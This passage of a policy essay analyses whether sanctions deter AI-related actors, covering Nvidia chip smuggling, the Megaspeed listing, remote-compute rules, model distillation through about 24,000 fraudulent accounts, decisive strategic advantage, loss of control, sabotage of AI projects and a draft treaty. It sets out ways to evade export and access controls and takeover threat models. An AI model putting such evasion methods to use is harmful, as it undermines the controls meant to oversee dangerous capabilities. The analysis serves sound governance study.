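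The smuggler also has to pay for shell companies, false papers and middlemen, and loses money if these cost more than $8,000 a chip. The estimate is too rough to show whether most smugglers make a profit. A shell company with no assets can also ignore the fine, like the companies Shavell describes that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

Prison is the more serious threat to the people involved. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips, who could get up to 20 years. At $40,000 each, that is about 7,500 chips. If he received the maximum sentence, he would serve about one day per chip, against a markup of $20,000 per chip that he would have to share with others. A smuggler's profits can keep growing long after the sentence reaches its maximum, although each new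 shipment gives investigators another chance to catch him.

Criminological evidence suggests that prosecutors would deter more people by catching a larger share of small dealers than by seeking longer sentences for a few big ones. The Commerce Department claims that financial penalties in export cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. Those penalties cover all kinds of goods, and a few large settlements could account for most of the total without making any particular smuggler more likely to be caught.

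None of these penalties falls on the Chinese developer that ends up with the chips. Just Security reports that in February 2026 a senior American official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If so, the dealers who supplied the chips took most of the legal risk, and DeepSeek's main loss was the markup it paid for them.

### Megaspeed

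Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese video game business, buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. It bought more than $4 billion worth, according to CNN reporting cited in Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy*. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Megaspeed's largest customer is the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which lent it money in 2024 through subsidiaries.

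American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and investigators visited the company with Singapore law enforcement officials. Tom's Hardware relays a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission.

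Nobody has proved that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The company denies it, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diverted chips. The US Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore's police have opened another. The US departments involved announced no charges when they confirmed their investigation in November 2026.

On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

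Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, doubted that the listing would have much effect. The Bureau had left out a provision extending the listing to foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the gap mainly affects weaker ones.

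The Megaspeed case is a poor deterrent whether or not the company is guilty. Megaspeed kept trading for more than two years after investigators became suspicious, so if it is guilty, other dealers can see how much money a company could make in that time. If it is innocent, dealers may conclude that obeying the rules does not protect a company with Chinese customers.

### Renting chips from abroad

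A Chinese developer can send its training data to a data centre in Malaysia and rent chips there instead of bringing them into China. The Bureau restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the rule in detail.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides companies headquartered in China with more remote computing than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips can supply. Data centres that work together are counted as one. Most companies also need a licence to ship any advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although the rule exempts certain companies with American ties.

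The exporter must find out what the data centre's operator knows about its customers. If the operator cannot or will not say, the Bureau will assume the exporter knew that the data centre was serving Chinese companies. This should make punishment more certain, because an exporter can no longer protect itself by not asking.

The rule could also deter data-centre owners. Suppose an owner makes $50 million from Chinese customers and expects future supplies of American chips to be worth $1 billion. A 5 per cent chance of losing those supplies would cancel out the gain from the Chinese business. Like the American allies in Miller's nuclear study, this owner depends on the United States for something it can't easily replace. But an owner that mostly serves Chinese customers has little other business to protect, so the threat is weakest against the companies that most concern the US government.

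The Bureau also used the new rule to say that an old one had already required exporters to get a licence if a Chinese company was the purchaser, or was the main remote user of a data centre's computing capacity. It said that companies that had read the old rule more narrowly should report themselves. Honest exporters could therefore face penalties for sales they thought were legal, which weakens the assurance that careful companies will be left alone.

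### Copying models through their answers

Distillation lets a developer gain some of a rival's abilities without obtaining the rival's chips or weights. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of evading its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

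China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected American claims of theft and credited the country's progress to years of investment and research. Beijing also disputes that Chinese companies distil American models on an "industrial" scale. Others point out that American developers trained their own models on material from the internet, often without permission. That may weaken the moral complaint, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that Chinese companies opened thousands of accounts under false names.

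It is less clear how much the Chinese developers gained from distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, acknowledges that training a model on another model's answers doesn't always improve it. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that say they were victims. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that this evidence does not show how much any particular Chinese developer relies on distillation.

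IAPS nonetheless argues that the developers went ahead because the expected cost was "trivial" compared with the value of what they took. They were likely to lose accounts, but that was the main penalty, and services that sold access through networks of false accounts could replace one within hours. If a new account costs $50, replacing all 24,000 would cost $1.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024, so saving even a small part of such a bill would be worth far more. Even detecting every account would not deter a developer at that price. Chip smugglers, by contrast, face a large penalty but will probably escape it.

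The US government has since threatened tougher penalties. In April 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would publicly name companies responsible for distillation and authorise sanctions against them. The White House promised to explore ways to hold such companies accountable, and the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese developers of open-weight models could face blocking sanctions. A developer that expects to gain $100 million from distillation should stop if it sees a 10 per cent chance of sanctions that would cost it $1 billion.

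*From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports giving the president discretion over imposing sanctions, because he can then offer to spare a company that stops. That would help with assurance, but discretion also makes the threat less credible, because a developer may expect the president to hold back whenever he wants something else from China. The nonproliferation laws Highsmith describes removed that discretion for this reason.

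On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted him in January of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and computing systems. It was the first time the US had used a 2022 law on stolen American trade secrets against Chinese entities. IAPS wants the government to use the same law against distillers, but whether a model's answers count as a trade secret is untested. Ding copied confidential files, so DeepSeek and Moonshot can infer little from his case about the risk they face.

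The next day the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. It cited the risk that the Chinese government could obtain the agencies' data, so DeepSeek could not expect to avoid the order by giving up distillation. The order therefore raised *r*, the first section's term for the chance of suffering harm even after complying.

Researchers would need to compare fraudulent traffic before and after the warnings to find out whether any of this reduced distillation, adjusting for changes in how well victims detect it. The public evidence is much more limited. In late October, Steptoe reported that the US government was still accusing Chinese developers of large-scale distillation and of catching up quickly. That makes a large deterrent effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

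### Why Washington hesitates

Governments that announce sanctions often have reasons not to enforce them. Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon used game theory to model this problem in *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (2014). If a government enforces its sanctions, its own firms can lose sales and market share. But if it doesn't, those firms have little reason to obey, and the sanctions fail.

Suppose that stopping forbidden chip sales would cost American companies $2 billion in profit, and that the government values keeping those chips out of China at $3 billion. If nobody else can supply similar chips, the government gains a net $1 billion by enforcing the ban. If Chinese buyers could replace half of the chips from other sources, enforcement is worth only $1.5 billion to the government but still costs the companies $2 billion. The government would then prefer not to enforce the ban, and companies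 that expect this will keep selling.

American chip policy fits the model quite well. Customers headquartered in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the three months to late July 2026, about 8 per cent of its revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restrictions and helped the company regain access to the Chinese market by December 2025. The Bureau relaxed its policy on the H200 a month later.

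The dispute over Megaspeed fits this pattern less well. White House and intelligence officials had reportedly wanted action against the company since autumn 2025. On 5 November 2026 Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why it was still not on the list, according to people cited in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. The Commerce Department denies the conversation took place, but Bessent publicly criticised the delay a week later. In Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*, he says the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had all favoured listing the company.

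According to unnamed officials, Lutnick resisted because listing Megaspeed could worsen trade tensions with China. Bapat and Kwon's model covers lost sales rather than this risk of retaliation. Lost sales may have mattered too, since Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Asia, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department. The model also treats the government as a single decision-maker, but here several departments that wanted to act had to wait for Commerce, which controlled the list and also promotes American business.

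Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and its decision to list Megaspeed. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) warns that a list without new additions loses value over time, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. The department finally listed Megaspeed less than two weeks after Huang resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, though Nvidia reinstated him on the day of the listing. The scandal seems to have made inaction more damaging to the government than enforcement, but officials can't rely on scandals to make future threats credible.

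Punishing a foreign company should be easier, but it can also hurt firms at home. In 1987 the US Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products for at least two years after a subsidiary sold advanced equipment to the Soviet Union. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours. American companies that used Toshiba's parts lobbied against the ban. The final law blocked imports only from the subsidiary, but it also barred the parent company from government contracts.

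### China's countermeasures

China can make American sanctions harder to impose. Ten days after the Bureau extended the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries, China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China's move was a successful act of compellence, since the two governments agreed within weeks to suspend both measures.

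A week after the sanctions over Google's secrets, China's Ministry of Commerce published draft rules for punishing foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* of 2 November 2026 reports that the ministry could bar offenders from investing in China, trading with it or entering the country. The draft would let the ministry lift these penalties if the offender stops and pays compensation, an assurance that many American sanctions lack.

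China is also trying to keep its technology and experts at home. Since September it has been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology-export rules in ways that endanger national security. In October it proposed adding 40 technologies, including some in AI, to its list of prohibited or restricted exports. American companies that need Chinese minerals or engineers now have another reason to ask Washington for restraint.

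### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argued in May 2025 that US AI chip export controls had failed because they gave Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years, according to SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*.

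Huang had an interest in selling more chips, and the fall in market share is weak evidence for his claim. Nvidia's share would have fallen even if Chinese factories had produced no more than before, because the United States had banned its best products. China had also been paying companies to replace foreign chips for years before 2022. The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers win customers, since developers that once preferred Nvidia had to try other chips. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained an image-generating model entirely on Huawei chips, though such a model needs much less computing than the company's best language models.

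Buyers who paid a 50% premium for smuggled Nvidia servers in 2025 presumably could not get equally good Chinese ones. If Chinese chips improve, developers will need fewer American ones, so the controls will do less to hold them back and the threat of a listing will deter them less. The United States can use its control of the best chips as leverage now, but each time it does, it gives Chinese buyers more reason to stop depending on American chips.

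### Separating fear from difficulty

The clearest effect of the controls is to deny Chinese developers American chips. The developers still try hard to get these chips, pay extra for them and rent them abroad, so they have evidently not given up the goal. If they have too few chips, it is because the rules made them scarce.

The best evidence of deterrence concerns facilitators. Nvidia could have kept selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and had a strong commercial reason to, but it put the company on its "no sell" list a month after investigators asked for its records. Fear of liability most likely explains this, although it may not have stopped the shipments to Megaspeed's subsidiary. The threat of Chinese retaliation also seems to have deterred the Commerce Department, if officials described its reasons accurately.

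The smugglers' $20,000 markup combines the two effects, paying partly for false papers and roundabout shipping and partly for the danger of arrest. Without any risk or difficulty, competition between dealers would bring the price in China close to the American price. The move to rented chips in Southeast Asia is just as hard to interpret, because developers may have wanted to avoid breaking the law or may simply have found renting easier than smuggling.

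The prices of smuggled chips could help to show whether dealers fear punishment or are finding it harder to smuggle. If the markup rose as soon as prosecutors announced many new arrests, and customs checks had not changed, dealers would probably be charging more for the risk of prison. If it rose only after new checks delayed shipments, that would suggest smuggling had become harder.

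## Can sanctions deter an actor that expects success to put it out of reach?

A powerful enough AI system might protect a state from punishment by helping it defeat an attack, do without foreign trade or frighten whoever tried to punish it. An actor that expects this protection has to worry about sanctions only if its project fails or if someone catches it before it finishes.

### When only failures are punished

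The formula in the first section made punishment equally likely whether the attempt succeeds or fails. To drop that assumption, let *p*₁ be the chance of punishment after a success and *p*₀ the chance after a failure. The attempt is then worth

*qB* − [*qp*₁ + (1 − *q*)*p*₀]*S*.

In the first section's example, the prize *B* and the penalty *S* were both 100 and the chance of success *q* was 30 per cent. If the actor faces a 40 per cent chance of punishment whether it succeeds or fails, the attempt is worth 30 − 40 = −10, and the actor refrains. If success brings immunity, *p*₁ is zero and the actor can be punished only if the attempt fails, which has a 70 per cent chance of happening. The attempt is then worth 30 − 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 30 − 28 = +2, so the actor goes ahead.

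The change is small because this attempt will probably fail. Immunity matters much more as a project gets closer to success. The table gives the penalty needed to deter an attempt on a prize worth 100, with a 40 per cent chance of punishment wherever punishment is possible.

| Chance of success | Penalty needed without immunity | Penalty needed if success brings immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75 | 107 |
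| 50% | 125 | 250 |
| 90% | 225 | 2,250 |

Early detection can restore deterrence. Suppose the authority has a chance *d* of discovering the project while it is still vulnerable. If it does, it stops the project and imposes the full penalty of 100. In the first example, the attempt is then worth 2(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, which is negative once *d* exceeds 2 per cent. If the project is already 90 per cent likely to succeed, *d* must exceed 46 per cent.

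The penalty still matters here, because if discovery only stopped the project, the first attempt would be worth 2(1 − *d*). This value never falls below zero, so an actor with little invested would have little reason not to try.

A company could also become safe from punishment without weapons if its government relied on the new system so heavily that no official would shut it down. The United States similarly tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help. Even partial immunity can defeat deterrence, although in the first example immunity would have to be nearly complete, because a 7 per cent chance of punishment after success would be enough to make that actor refrain.

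### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power so large that the holder can impose its will and nobody can punish it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the term as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI could provide such an advantage. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to speed up every kind of military innovation. They suggest that a developer might build it by letting AI systems do AI research on their own, a process they call an intelligence recursion. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made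 overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

The winner might then find ways to defeat other countries' nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention sensors that reveal submarines, AI systems that locate mobile missile launchers, and missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. They call the result a "strategic monopoly", as distinct from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for example, destroy a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons.

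Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make a decisive advantage possible. To gain one, an actor would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to something short of disaster, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. They cite several other researchers for this view, including Coates, who concludes that being the only actor with powerful AI would probably not be enough.

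The arithmetic of a first strike supports the sceptics. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear warheads and the attacker can stop each one, on the ground or in flight, with 99 per cent probability. If the failures are independent, three warheads get through on average, and the chance that none does is about 5 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need a probability above 99.98 per cent for each warhead. These odds would not apply to a single breakthrough that disabled all the warheads in the same way, but the attacker would have to trust it without a full test.

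The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about nuclear retaliation, at least while the weapons that would defeat it are hypothetical. But a state can escape economic sanctions with a much smaller advantage. Patell and Guest point out that if AI brings massive economic growth, sums that look very large today may seem trivial later. A fine or a lost export market would then deter the winner much less, even if it still feared nuclear war. Growth on that scale would presumably take years of building factories and power plants, so trade sanctions would still have some effect for a while after the breakthrough.

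### When belief is enough

An actor responds to its own estimates, so a threat can fail to deter it because it expects an advantage that turns out to be impossible. Suppose the actor in the first example sees a 10 per cent chance that success would bring complete immunity and a decisive advantage worth 1,000. Otherwise, success is worth the usual 100 and leaves a 40 per cent chance of punishment. On average, success is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × (100 − 40) = 154. The whole attempt is worth 0.3 × 154 − 0.7 × 40 ≈ +18, so the actor goes ahead. It would still go ahead if it put the chance of a decisive advantage at only 4 per cent.

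Most of this comes from the size of the prize. Without the larger prize, a 10 per cent chance of immunity would lower the expected penalty only from 40 to 38.8, and the actor would still refrain. Persuading governments that AI will not let anyone dominate the world might therefore strengthen deterrence more than a heavier sanction would.

The same belief can alarm rivals. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments that think American AI threatens their survival may be tempted to attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. These governments may also misjudge who is behind a project. For example, Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company whose AlphaGo program mastered Go, with the power of the American state.

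The leading state could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to abuse its advantage. But if success puts it beyond punishment, nobody can punish it for breaking that promise. Making sacrifices beforehand to show good faith does not solve this, since an aggressive state would willingly make them to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about arrangements such as placing assets in escrow, which the state would forfeit if it broke its word, though the amounts might have to be enormous. They think reassurance becomes easier if rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would use one against them.

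### The fear of losing control

A developer might also build a superintelligent system and then lose control of it. An actor can weigh this outcome as it would a sanction, although it isn't one, because nobody has to threaten it or carry it out. Immunity from punishment offers no protection against it.

Suppose an actor is certain that success would bring a prize worth 1,000 and immunity from sanctions, so that the attempt is worth 300 − 28 = 272. If it values a catastrophic loss of control at −10,000, it will not make the attempt if it thinks that a little over 8 per cent of successes would end that way.

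A race weakens this fear. If a rival will take the same gamble anyway, refraining doesn't remove the danger, and the actor may prefer to take the gamble itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone, and that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public.

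Company leaders have already accepted risks far above Compton's limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence and so has reason to stress such statements. But both men run companies that build advanced AI, so their fear has evidently not stopped them.

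### Penalties in models of an AI race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses game theory to work out when penalties would make racing developers more careful. It models two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability *a* of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

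If the prize is large, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when (1 − *a*)*s* is greater than 1, because the extra speed outweighs the risk. But an unsafe developer can also take the whole prize from a safe rival, so developers drift towards unsafe behaviour whenever 3(1 − *a*)*s* is greater than 1, a much easier condition to meet. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the model gives three zones.

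| Chance of disaster | Better for the two developers | What they end up doing without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues then added developers that stay safe themselves but slow down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher down. If the penalty is severe enough to stop both developers, an unsafe developer can no longer take the prize from a safe one that punishes. Unsafe behaviour then prevails only if (1 − *a*)*s* is greater than 1, so the penalty produces safe behaviour throughout the middle zone.

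Penalties can do harm in the lowest zone. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, two unsafe developers expect 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 times as much of the prize as two safe ones, so penalties that made both act safely would cut their expected gain by about a quarter. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a review of this work, reports that punishing all unsafe behaviour leads to over-regulation in this zone. Han and colleagues found that rewarding safe developers avoids this problem.

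The model assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so it greatly overstates the danger of over-regulating capabilities that could also harm outsiders. Suppose that the same 10 per cent chance of disaster also threatened outsiders with harm ten times as large as the prize. The expected harm to outsiders would equal the whole prize, far more than the 35 per cent gained by moving faster, so a penalty that enforced safety would be well worthwhile.

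*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) examines a different remedy, in which developers may promise each other to be safe and face punishment only if they break the promise. According to the 2022 review, this sharply reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle zone without suppressing useful risk-taking in the lowest one. But a real developer that expected success to protect it from punishment could refuse to promise, or promise and then break the promise at the end.

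The penalties in these models apply during the race, while the unsafe developer still has something to lose. *To regulate or not* (2019) set out an early version of the model, in which an unsafe developer risks discovery at every step. If the risk is 5 per cent per step, the developer has a 36 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 20 steps, but an 86 per cent chance for three. If AI systems compressed years of research into months, inspectors would also have less time to notice anything.

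An experiment with human players suggests that a bigger expected loss may not change behaviour much. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar race in pairs. Unsafe choices moved a player ahead 1.5 times as fast but raised the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when behind.

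This is weak evidence about sanctions. The players risked an accident rather than a regulator's penalty, and the findings about opponents and falling behind came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed. The game's rules may also explain part of the result. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player who was losing badly had little reason to be careful.

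### Sabotage instead of sanctions

If sanctions may come too late, states could threaten to disable a dangerous project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival's project would threaten other states' survival whether the rival kept control of its system or lost it. Each state should therefore expect its rivals to disable any project that seems likely to produce a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States and China are already close to this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and sabotage.

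They describe a ladder of responses that begins with espionage. The next rung is covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, followed by open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Physical attacks on data centres come next, and threats to things unrelated to AI are at the top.

Sabotage can stop an actor that no threat would deter, and it doesn't require a court, an ally or influence over the target's trade. But it is an act of force against another state. Sanctions also offer a better reward for compliance, because a government can lift an embargo more easily than it can replace a ruined data centre.

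Most of the ladder deters by denial, so it has to make success very unlikely. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 1,000, has a 30 per cent chance of building it, and must spend 50 on the attempt. If sabotage has a chance *m* of ruining the project, the attempt has an expected value of 300(1 − *m*) − 50, and the state gives up only if *m* is above 83 per cent. At 60 per cent, the attempt is still worth 70. If discovery also brought sanctions costing 150, with the same 60 per cent chance, the attempt would be worth 70 − 0.6 × 150 = −20. Sanctions could therefore make up for unreliable sabotage, as long as they took effect before the state succeeded.

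### Detection and timing

The most detailed objections to MAIM come from MIRI, which promotes its own proposal. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. An actor must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and the other side must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly.

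Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that developers approach that line gradually, like Schelling's child wading into the water, as their systems take over more of the research. General improvements in a system's programming ability also tend to make it better at AI research. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training.

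Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage gives rivals the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding. But the threat doesn't depend entirely on inspections, since spies and satellites provide some information without the target's consent.

A rival must also detect and stop a project within its "breakout time", the time the project needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level, as Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI report. Hendrycks replies that automated research would probably take months to produce superintelligence, and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. MIRI answers that the research might go faster, and that waiting for it to begin leaves almost no room for error. Even at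 the tenfold speed that Hendrycks and his co-authors use as an example, a three-month delay in responding would allow two and a half years' worth of additional progress.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers closely track a model's performance during training and can return to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises, by its own account a limited sample, in which American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, slowing progress without stopping it. But delay alone is a poor deterrent. In the earlier example, if delay lowered the chance of success from 30 to 20 per cent, the attempt would still be worth 150.

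A state might also protect its project. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this would be slow and extremely expensive. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and remain exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could also attack it during construction. Barnett and Scher are less sure that sabotage would remain possible, because the target learns from each attack and closes a weakness. They also point out that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep model weights from terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in.

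### Escalation

If covert methods stop working, only more violent ones are left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that if projects are well protected, states would have to rely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. MIRI similarly expects that states would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, because sabotage can't guarantee that the project fails, and that a misjudged cyberattack could start a war.

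Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that states can manage this danger, as they did with nuclear weapons. They recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate their responses, build more cyber weapons so that missiles are unnecessary, and place large data centres far from cities. They also want states to agree not to fortify their projects, on the model of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Inspections would help spare data centres that only run ordinary consumer services, and any deterrent threat needs to offer that assurance. For the longer run, they suggest switches that would let several states jointly turn off a dangerous project.

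These measures would probably make MAIM safer, but most of them require cooperation between states that are threatening to attack each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a temporary standoff that gives states time to build better ways to verify what others are doing. MAIM would be far less convincing as a permanent arrangement, because it could fail as soon as one project became too secret or too fast to stop.

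MIRI accepts part of the case for MAIM. A government may refuse to risk an enormous investment even if the expected gain is positive, so an uncertain threat of sabotage could still make a cautious leader hold back, though it could also encourage a frightened one to hurry.

### Graduated responses in a draft agreement

MIRI instead proposes drawing the red line much earlier. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level some existing models already exceed, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility.

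At half its maximum speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the banned level, so a cheat with little hardware would risk discovery for a long time. But according to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed for a given ability falls by about two thirds each year. After two years at that rate, this cluster could reach the same ability in about five months. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient, and requires governments to penalise researchers who break the rules.

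A government that suspects a violation would first notify the accused government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this didn't settle the matter, the coalition's Executive Council could order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring or make the government give up hardware. It could also call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as sabotaging a project, seizing its chips or bombing a data centre.

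Protective Actions are a last resort. Except in an emergency, governments would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that took a Protective Action would have to state publicly its target and its conditions for stopping, and to stop once the threat was gone. The draft forbids using Protective Actions to seize territory or impose regime change, and the Council would review each one afterwards.

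These rules provide the assurance that MAIM mostly leaves to informal understandings. They also apply sanctions before a project can protect its owner, when sanctions have the best chance of working. However, sanctions often take months to hurt, so the emergency exception could matter more than the rule. A government that believed its rival was weeks from superintelligence would have little reason to start with sanctions such as visa bans.

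Enforcement would be hardest against the United States and China, the Council's first and leading members. The Council decides by consensus, so either country could probably block a finding against itself. Under the draft, any member may take Protective Actions on credible evidence without waiting for the Council. The final threat between the two countries would therefore be much the same as under MAIM, though an earlier and clearer red line would give them more time to settle the dispute peacefully. The draft also includes a request that members not retaliate against a justified attack, but a nuclear power might well ignore it if its data centre had just been bombed.

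A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that members worried about a similar exit could install switches in each other's chip clusters, or keep important hardware in third countries that could confiscate it. A government that expected superintelligence to put it beyond punishment would then lose its chips on leaving, before it could finish building the superintelligence.

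## Which AI controls suit which actors?

Fines and trade restrictions may restrain most companies but have no effect on someone who wants mass death. A good threat may be enough if a few violations would be tolerable. But if a single violation could be catastrophic, governments also need controls that work on people who don't fear punishment.

### How many undeterred actors are too many?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), used the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Few of them can do much damage with current tools. But if a new technology let each of them destroy a city, Bostrom argues, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every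 attacker.

Suppose 1,000 actors could cause a catastrophe with AI, and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying this year. The chance that none of them tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so at least one attempt is almost certain. If threatened sanctions deter 90 per cent of those who would have tried, each actor's chance falls to 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one attempt is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Also cutting the number of capable actors to 50 lowers that chance to about 5 per cent.

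| Capable actors | Chance that each one tries | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
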